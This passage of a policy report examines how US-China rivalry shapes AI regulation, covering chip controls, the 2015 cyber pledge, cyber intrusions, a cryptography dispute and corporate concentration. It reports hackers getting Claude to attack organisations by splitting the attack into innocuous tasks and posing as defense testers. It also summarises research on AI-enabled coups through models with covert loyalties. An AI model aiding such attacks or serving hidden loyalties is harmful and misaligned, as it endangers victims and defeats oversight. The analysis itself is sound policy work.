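A divided market can make national rules easier to enforce. China requires chatbots to pass an assessment and blocks most foreign chatbots, so a company cannot avoid the assessment by serving Chinese users from abroad. American states have no such barrier, so if California required its developers' models to refuse requests for help with malware, a user could switch to a Chinese open-weight model within minutes. Separate systems also let countries keep different rules on issues where they will never agree. For example, the United States would not accept China's political censorship as part of a common standard.

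Another possible benefit of separation is fewer shared failures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each AI system has a 10 percent chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the whole world uses one system, the chance of a worldwide failure is 10 percent. With two independent systems, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent.

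The split therefore helps if the harm stays with the users of the system that failed, as when a faulty update shuts down hospitals' computers. It makes things worse if one failure is enough to hurt everybody, as when a model helps someone make a pathogen. The dangers that most need common rules are mostly of the second kind. The two systems are also less independent than the calculation assumes, because Chinese companies have trained models on the outputs of American models and may have copied their flaws.

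The strongest argument that the split could help regulation is based on the chip bottleneck. As long as almost everyone needs American-designed chips, Washington can set conditions for data centers abroad. When it approved chips for companies backed by Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in November 2025, the terms reportedly included cybersecurity measures and safeguards against Chinese access. It could demand safety tests of large models in the same way, and its control over supply could also help verify a future agreement.

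But Washington has used the bottleneck mainly against China, and each new restriction gives China and its customers another reason to work around the bottleneck. By April 2026, American lawmakers were warning about gaps in the controls as China appeared to be making breakthroughs in chipmaking, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers push for tighter curbs on China's access to chipmaking tools* (2026). The United States probably has years rather than decades to use its position in chips to spread safety rules.

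### Technology conflict and privacy in China

Conflict over technology may also change how much data protection people want. Lee, Larsen and Wu (2025), in *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, ran a randomized online experiment with Chinese internet users. They reminded some participants of competition with the United States in AI, or of American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. They measured how willing participants were to share personal data with private companies, the central government and local government. They registered the experiment in advance, which makes it harder to report only convenient results.

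The reminders made people more willing to share data with private companies, especially men and people with a college education. Lee and colleagues infer from this pattern that nationalism was probably responsible, and they conclude that such reminders can increase sharing with the government too. But the reminders also strengthened people's belief that data help Chinese companies compete in AI, so some participants may have become more willing to share because they thought their data were more useful, without feeling more patriotic.

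The Chinese experiment is better evidence about the effect of rivalry than the 2018 American survey experiment, which could not show the effect of hearing about the race because all its participants had read about it. But the Chinese experiment measured willingness to share data, not support for privacy law. If people share data more readily when they feel their country is under attack, companies will meet less resistance to collecting it. The effect on the law itself is probably smaller, because Beijing writes its data rules without waiting for public demand.

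## How cyber conflict affects regulation

The threat of American sanctions produced the clearest rule that the United States and China have made for cyberspace. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack companies to steal secrets for its own businesses. Chinese intrusions fell sharply, although the decline began before the agreement. About three years later, the United States accused China of violating it.

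### A promise made under threat

In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant traced years of corporate theft to one unit of the Chinese army. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five of the unit's officers. One had allegedly taken pipe designs from Westinghouse, which builds nuclear reactors, while the company was negotiating with a Chinese state firm. The officers were unlikely to be tried in the United States, but the charges showed that the US government could trace a theft to named people.

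In April 2015 Obama authorized sanctions on hackers who seriously threatened American security or the economy, and by September newspapers were reporting that officials were preparing to use them against Chinese companies. On September 16 he called the alleged theft of trade secrets "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. Xi, who was due in Washington the next week, had already sent a senior security official to negotiate.

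Suppose a theft is worth v to China, the threatened sanctions would cost it k, and Washington traces the theft and responds with probability q. Stealing pays only if v is greater than qk. If v is $100 million and k is $500 million, stealing stops paying once q exceeds 20 percent. The indictments raised q, and the sanctions order raised k. By its own account, the United States gave up nothing, since Obama said it did not spy for commercial gain.

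*The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (White House, 2015) records the terms that Obama and Xi announced together. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. They would also answer each other's requests for help with investigations, hold regular high-level talks and set up a hotline. Xi had told Obama that he could not guarantee the behavior of 1.3 billion people, and the word "knowingly" lets an accused government blame freelance hackers.

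The pledge also depends on why a hacker steals something, which the victim often cannot see.

| Operation | Did the pledge forbid it? |
| --- | --- |
| Stealing reactor designs to help a Chinese competitor | Yes |
| Stealing the same designs to plan an attack on the reactor | No |
| Copying the personnel files of American officials | No |
| Hiding in a power company's network to be able to shut it down | No |

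### What the counts show

The best-known measurements come from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye on 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Network compromises by these groups fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. In FireEye's *Statement for the Record* (2015), a company witness had told Congress that he expected some decrease in intrusions at best. The law professor Jack Goldsmith had also doubted the agreement, but his *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts* (2016) acknowledged the fall.

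The agreement can explain only part of this decline, which began more than a year earlier, in mid-2014. CyberScoop reported that the decline sped up shortly before and after the announcement. FireEye thought Xi had contributed by bringing the army's hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends, and Washington by exposing and indicting hackers. All of this happened within about three years, so nobody can separate the effects with confidence.

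FireEye's counts have other weaknesses. The company saw mainly its own customers' networks, and hackers could have lowered the count by becoming stealthier, without stealing less. It counted compromises rather than the value of what hackers took, and it included intrusions that the pledge allowed. Thirteen groups still broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the agreement. Even so, the fall in intrusions was probably real. FireEye sells protection against hackers, so it had little reason to report fewer attacks. According to MIT Technology Review, American intelligence officials privately supported its finding, and Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) cited security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its promise.

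That did not last. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with a long campaign of theft that it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and American officials said China had violated the agreement. By then the United States had put tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over stolen technology. The threat of punishment deters only while the other side can still avoid it, so the tariffs may have left Beijing with less reason to hold back.

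The agreement does fairly well on the four questions used to assess the Cold War rules. The rivalry came before the agreement and helped motivate it, since Washington objected to theft that helped Chinese competitors. Without economic competition, there would have been little to forbid. But the agreement was a political promise with no penalties of its own, and China seems to have kept it for only two or three years. Its best lesson for AI is that a rule can work for a time without inspectors if victims can trace violations and their government can respond credibly. This approach could work for a rule against attacks using AI agents, but not for a limit on training, because a secret training run has no victim to report it.

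### Cyber conflict since 2015

The most serious Chinese operations Washington has reported since then would not violate the 2015 pledge. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had kept access to the networks of some American infrastructure operators for at least five years. Its targets included energy, water, transport and communications. The agencies concluded that it was preparing to disrupt services in a crisis or war, because its choice of targets made little sense for ordinary spying. Another group, Salt Typhoon, hacked at least nine American telecom companies, took call records and intercepted the private communications of some officials and politicians.

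China denies these charges and makes its own. Chinese agencies have called Volt Typhoon an American fabrication. In 2025 police in Harbin accused three alleged agents of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic spying agency, of attacking the computers of the Asian Winter Games. The Ministry of State Security later accused the NSA of breaking into the center that keeps China's official time. Outsiders cannot check much of this, but Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 had already shown that the United States hacked Chinese targets. FireEye thought the leaks made it harder for Washington to rebuke Beijing over economic espionage.

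AI has begun to carry out parts of cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The hackers split the attack into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that it was testing defenses for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though it sometimes produced invalid passwords. China denied involvement, and Anthropic published too little technical detail for others to confirm who was responsible.

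Models have become much better at hacking since then, and the strongest can now complete most of the simulated network attack described earlier. Anthropic could at least close the hackers' accounts, which the developer of an open-weight model could not have done.

### Trust after an attack

A discovered attack makes the attacker's other promises less believable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington sees a 70 percent chance that Beijing keeps its promises and a 30 percent chance that it cheats. An honest government still gets blamed for an attack in 10 percent of years, because freelancers act alone and investigators make mistakes. A cheating government gets caught in 60 percent of years. After one attack, the chance that Beijing is honest falls to

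(0.7 × 0.1) / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 28 percent.

In the earlier example, where h was 10 and g was 6, an agreement was worth signing only if the chance of cheating was below 40 percent. A single attack raises that chance from 30 to 72 percent, which prevents the agreement. The agreement would be worth signing again only after two years without an attack.

Governments tolerate some spying, partly because they expect it. Washington and Beijing agreed to the AI incident channel despite the Salt Typhoon hacks, which had not broken any promise between them. Spying can even support arms control, as satellite surveillance did during the Cold War. A government that hacked a rival's laboratory might discover a secret training run. But hacking is more intrusive than satellite surveillance, because a hacker who can read a laboratory's files may also be able to copy or alter its models. Neither country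 is likely to accept hacking as a form of inspection.

### Access that looks like preparation for war

Hidden access also makes a crisis easier to misread. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival had compromised its systems, so both sides might expect to win. A state might also overestimate a threat. If American engineers found Chinese malware in a port's computers during a dispute over Taiwan, they might not be able to tell whether it was there to collect shipping data or to stop ships from leaving. An officer who assumed the worst might recommend striking first.

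Existing rules don't address cyber intrusions into critical infrastructure well. In 2015 a group of UN experts from 20 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that states should not damage one another's critical infrastructure in peacetime. The rule is voluntary, and it arguably doesn't cover an intruder who waits inside a network without damaging anything.

A stricter rule would be hard to negotiate. The two countries cannot give up hidden points of access in small, equal steps, as they could with missiles, because once a government reveals one, the other side closes it and learns how the intruder got in. The danger created by this secrecy gives both countries a good reason to want limits, but the secrecy also makes limits difficult to verify, because neither could be sure that the other had declared every point of access.

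### The cryptography dispute

Fear of attack can also lead a government to restrict its own researchers. On December 2, 2026, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* revealed that American AI companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Cryptography protects bank transfers, private messages and military communications by making them very hard to read without a secret key. The three American agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat but urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers.

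The next day The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). By December 8 the NSA was disputing reports that it had requested a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

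The companies did not announce a pause. In a joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models, had promptly told the government, and had restricted access to the findings. They said they would not publish their methods. They also said the weaknesses do not affect the American post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies now plan to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027 instead of over several years.

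They also cited Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she supports disclosing discoveries carefully but opposes slowing research. Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried and failed to break it. She also argues that nobody can keep mathematics inside one country or a few laboratories. The article discloses that Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.

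Her argument is strong before anyone has found a weakness. If Chinese laboratories would find the weakness eight months after American ones, an immediate warning gives defenders eight months to replace their systems. If American laboratories had first paused for three months, defenders would have only five. After the warning, there is a better case for a narrow pause on developing the attack, because defenders can start replacing a weak system without seeing a finished attack, and further work gives spies more to steal. A pause on all cryptography research would still be a mistake, because it would stop the companies from testing the replacements. On November 30 Anthropic published new findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some post-quantum systems. Goldwasser thinks the attack they describe would take far more resources than anyone has today, but defenders still need to know its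 limits.

The dispute complicates the view that rivalry weakens rules for a country's own developers. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If the report is accurate, fear of foreign hackers has led the government to restrict unreleased models, which Congress has not done. But the government makes these requests in secret, and they are not binding. Other developers cannot learn what standard they must meet, and a later administration could drop the practice without telling anyone. Beijing cannot see the restraint either, so it has no reason to match it.

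### Whether a serious incident brings rules

Many people expect strong AI rules only after a disaster. The US–Soviet hotline and the nuclear test ban followed the Cuban missile crisis, and the US and China set up the AI incident channel after American companies' AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. A visible incident makes a danger harder to dismiss and gives legislators a reason to act quickly.

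Disasters don't always lead to new rules, and the ones that don't are easy to forget. In 2017 Russian malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine around the world and caused about $10 billion in damage, by the White House's estimate. Western governments responded with sanctions and indictments, but not a new treaty. After Salt Typhoon, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that telecom companies had a legal duty to secure their networks. It withdrew the ruling ten months later, under new leadership. The 2015 agreement, by contrast, followed years of evidence and a specific threat rather than a single catastrophe.

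Who gets blamed for a cyber disaster probably affects regulation as much as the size of the disaster. If an American company lost control of its AI agents and they shut down hospitals, Congress would have a reason to regulate American developers. If Chinese hackers did the same damage with a Chinese model, Congress might tighten chip export controls and give American developers more freedom in the name of defense. Investigators can take months to establish who was behind a cyberattack, so Congress might choose a response before knowing who was responsible.

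## How concentration of power and wealth affects regulation

The companies that found the weaknesses in cryptography are among the few that Washington depends on to stay ahead of China. Critics of the race think this dependence undermines regulation. They argue that rivalry turns a few companies into national assets, the government gives them public support and lighter rules, and the companies grow richer and use their wealth to shape later rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group that wants tighter control over large technology companies, describes much of this process in *US-China AI Race* (2023).

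### How much the largest companies hold

Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power. In 2025 four of them (Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft) spent roughly $400 billion on buildings and equipment, much of it for AI. Alibaba, one of China's biggest spenders, had planned about $53 billion over three years. In October 2025 Nvidia became the first company worth $5 trillion. By then it and six other technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, up from about a fifth in late 2022.

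The gap in private AI investment between the United States and China is recent. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) reports that Chinese startups attracted 48 percent of global equity funding for AI startups in 2017, while American startups attracted 38 percent. In 2024 private investors put about $109 billion into AI in the United States and $9 billion in China, according to Stanford University's AI Index, which leaves out much of China's state funding.

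These figures show that the largest American companies grew during the rivalry, but don't establish that the rivalry caused their growth. Demand for AI after ChatGPT would have enriched Nvidia even if China had no AI industry. Facebook and Google were already giants before anyone in Washington talked much about an AI race, so their wealth may have preceded the argument about competing with China.

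### The China argument in antitrust and privacy

Antitrust law limits what dominant companies may do and sometimes allows a court to break them up. In April 2018 a news photographer took a picture of Mark Zuckerberg's notes at a congressional hearing. They included an answer in case anyone proposed splitting up Facebook: "break up strengthens Chinese companies". The AI Now Institute documents how others took up the argument.

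| Date | Who made the argument | What they opposed | Their reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 2019 | Sheryl Sandberg of Facebook | Breaking up technology companies | China will not break up its own |
| September 2021 | CCIA, a lobby group for Amazon, Apple, Google and others | House antitrust bills | Limits on mergers would not apply to foreign rivals |
| September 2021 | Twelve former security officials | The same bills | The United States could lose its technological lead to China |
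| September 2022 | US Chamber of Commerce | A federal privacy bill | The country is in a global race to lead in AI |

Politico found that all twelve former officials had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to large technology companies. Those ties are a reason to check the officials' argument, but not enough to dismiss it. A ban on mergers would bind only American companies, but it would weaken the United States only if large companies innovate more by buying competitors than by competing with them. President Biden took the opposite view in a July 2021 order, arguing that the answer to foreign monopolies was more competition at home. The privacy argument was weaker still, because China had passed its own broad data protection law in 2021.

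Neither the main antitrust bills nor the privacy bill became law. The China argument may have contributed to their failure, but the antitrust bills also faced heavy lobbying on other grounds, and some Democrats feared the bills would make it harder to remove harmful posts.

The argument did much less to stop antitrust lawsuits. The first Trump administration sued Google and Facebook in late 2020, and both cases continued under Biden. In 2024 a judge ruled that Google had illegally kept a monopoly in search. A year later he declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI companies had begun to compete with Google. Meta, Facebook's parent company, won its case in November 2025 when another judge found that it faced real competition from YouTube and TikTok. TikTok was Chinese-owned at the time, so Chinese competition did help Meta in court, but the competition was for users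 and did not involve national security.

### Public support and its conditions

Calls for public funding of AI began partly as a complaint that the field was concentrated in a few large companies. In 2021 a commission on AI and national security, led by Eric Schmidt, warned that the cost of computing power was squeezing out startups. One proposed remedy was a shared national pool of data and computing power for researchers. The AI Now Institute objected that the government would probably rent the computers from the same large companies.

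Government support has since grown well beyond research. Data & Society (2026), another research institute, finds that the Trump administration has reduced the financial risk of building data centers, opened foreign markets to American AI infrastructure and bought stakes in companies that supply the industry. In August 2025, for example, it agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Intel had fallen far behind Nvidia, so such support does not always strengthen the leading company.

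Critics disagree about whether AI companies are using the government or the reverse. *AI First* (2026), by the Climate and Community Institute, which campaigns for public control of the economy, describes a corporate takeover of the state. Data & Society puts more stress on the government's use of its own power for political ends. There is evidence for both views. Several officials with influence over AI policy came from the industry, including Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, who had worked at Scale AI. But the government has also cost its favored companies money. A 2025 report by the AI Now Institute calls the arms race "a double-edged sword" for some of them, because export controls closed off a large market for Nvidia and Oracle.

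Wealth can become political influence without a foreign rival. Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $10 billion, and a $50 million campaign would raise the chance of defeating it by two percentage points. A company that bears 30 percent of the cost would lose $3 billion under the rule, so the campaign would save it an expected $60 million, enough to justify funding the campaign alone. A company that bears 1 percent would save an expected $2 million, so it would leave the campaign to others. Lobbying is therefore more worthwhile for companies in a concentrated industry, though money doesn't guarantee success, as the AI industry's losses in the 2026 midterms showed.

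### China's campaign against its own platforms

Rivalry does not shield large companies everywhere. China cracked down on Alibaba and its peers during its trade war with the United States, after years of treating them gently. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) attributes the earlier leniency to support from the top leadership, lobbying by the companies, and regulators who did not want to endanger growth. Censorship also muted public complaints, so leaders learned of problems late and then reacted all at once.

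China's reaction against its technology companies began in autumn 2020, about a year and a half after Sandberg said that China would not break them up. Officials stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, 48 hours before it was due to become the largest in history. Regulators fined Alibaba and Meituan a total of $3.3 billion for antitrust violations. In July 2021 they opened a cybersecurity investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi two days after it listed its shares in New York. Sandberg was right in a narrow sense, because China did not break up Alibaba by court order, but American companies faced nothing as severe as these measures.

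Rivalry seems to have influenced which industries the campaign hit. A Leiden University lecturer writing for Stanford's DigiChina project points out that it largely spared chips, robotics and biotechnology, and that venture investment in Chinese technology reached a record in 2021. Zhang adds that the campaign gave the government more leverage to push companies toward advanced technologies that would help it compete with the United States. On this evidence, rivalry protected strategic industries rather than rich companies in general.

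Singer and Sheehan offer a different explanation. They find that Beijing tightens control when it feels confident in China's technology and loosens it when it feels behind. In 2021 Chinese companies dominated the facial recognition market and the economy grew by 8.4 percent, so a crackdown seemed to carry little risk. The softer AI rules of 2023 also fit this pattern, but the economy had slumped by then, so it is impossible to tell from them whether confidence or growth mattered more.

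The period since DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is a better test, because Chinese AI has looked strong while the economy has stayed weak. At first Beijing courted the companies. In February 2025 Xi met technology founders, including Alibaba's Jack Ma, in what analysts called a "symbolic" end to the crackdown (Fortune, 2025). Enforcement then picked up again. In July 2026 regulators ordered the travel company Trip.com to give up 5.2 billion yuan (about $760 million) for pressing hotels into exclusive deals and demanding their lowest prices (Xinhua, *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy*, 2026). In September they began investigating units of Meituan and Alibaba (The Straits Times, *China investigates Meituan and Alibaba units for suspected antitrust violations*, 2026).

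Both companies also build some of China's leading AI models, but this did not protect their other businesses. However, the cases concern prices and market conduct, not AI safety, and analysts quoted by Chen (2026) in *‘Not a crackdown’* do not expect a return to the crackdown of 2021.

The campaign did not spread power more widely either. In The Strategist's interview *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang said that it had entrenched the dominant companies, because investors lost confidence and few new competitors appeared. Government funds also took "golden shares", small stakes in key subsidiaries that give officials a say over content and other decisions. Zhang thinks regulators should have blocked the companies' acquisitions much earlier. China's experience shows that a government can discipline its largest companies during a technology race, but much of the power those companies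 lost went to the state.

### How a small group could seize a state

Wealth buys influence over a government, but *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI might let a few people replace the government itself. Anyone who seizes power today needs soldiers to obey and officials to keep the country running, and the attempt can fail if enough of them refuse. If AI systems could do that work, the plotters would need far fewer people.

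They describe three dangers:

- **Open loyalty.** A head of state replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems built to obey the leader, even when an order is illegal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone at a developer trains a model to serve them covertly. The model helps build its successors and passes the loyalty on, and the armed forces later adopt one of them.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people control AI much stronger than anyone else's, and use it to plan, hack and design weapons while their opponents have nothing comparable.

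Rivalry between the US and China makes secrecy easier to justify. A laboratory that fears Chinese spies has good reason to limit who can see its strongest model and how it was trained. But that also makes it easier to hide a model's secret loyalty to a person or group, or an ability that has not been released. Rivalry can also justify merging the leading laboratories into one national project, which would remove the competitors best placed to notice or resist a plot to seize power.

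Davidson and his coauthors propose outside audits for hidden loyalties, rules against AI helping anyone seize power, and access to strong systems for several independent bodies. Most of this can be done while keeping secrets from Beijing, since an auditor with a security clearance can examine a model without publishing its weights. But if only the NSA sees unreleased models, Congress and the courts learn less about them, as do foreign spies, and the agency answers to a president who might be the one seeking more power.

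The argument that AI could enable a coup depends on systems that can replace large numbers of soldiers and officials, which current AI cannot do. A coup would also have to survive resistance from people who still controlled weapons, power stations and data centers. These obstacles suggest that such a coup is not imminent, but they are a weaker reason to postpone the safeguards, because a group that already had AI this capable could block them.

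### Countries outside the contest

Most countries would share the harm from an AI catastrophe but have little influence over the companies that might cause one. Some governments are trying to gain influence by building up AI at home. The European Commission has announced a €20 billion plan for "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips, and France announced about €110 billion in investment pledges at its 2025 AI summit. The AI Now Institute considers these sums small compared with American private investment. Nvidia promotes such projects as "sovereign AI", but a government that fills its data center with Nvidia's chips still depends on an American supplier and American export rules.

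The European Union has more influence than most governments because companies want its customers. Even so, it weakened its AI rules in 2026, partly to keep access to the best models. A poorer country with a small market lacks that leverage. It can download a Chinese open-weight model for free, but this gives it no say in how the developer tests the next one. It can also join the World AI Cooperation Organization, but China proposed and hosts that body. The United States and China could also agree on safety rules without consulting other countries. Those countries might well benefit, but they would have no way to object if the two powers used safety as a reason to keep advanced AI for themselves.

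### Whether a few developers are easier to regulate

Concentration may also help regulators. Suppose each developer has a 5 percent chance of secretly breaking a safety rule in a given year. With three developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95³, or 14 percent. With 50, it is 92 percent. Inspectors can also watch three companies more closely than 50. In the 2013 racing model, adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster, so breaking up a leading laboratory could make a race more dangerous.

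The regulation of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer is an encouraging precedent. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. DuPont came to support worldwide limits, partly because it expected to sell substitutes, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in 1987. Large AI companies might also support testing rules out of commercial interest, because they can afford the tests more easily than small developers can. Alexander estimates that tests would cost $25 million, which would add 25 percent to a $100 million training budget but barely affect the largest ones. The companies would have less reason to support a ban on the most powerful models, because they would have no substitute to sell.

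Having few developers makes it easier to check compliance with a rule but can make it harder to impose one. A government can easily suspend one of 50 small suppliers, but it would hesitate to suspend a company whose models its army and hospitals use every day. Buying from several existing developers would reduce that dependence without increasing the number of developers.

Antitrust law can hinder safety. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, a customer or a prosecutor could accuse them of restricting competition. Congress could exempt such agreements, but it would need someone to check that the companies were using the delay for safety research and not to keep prices high.
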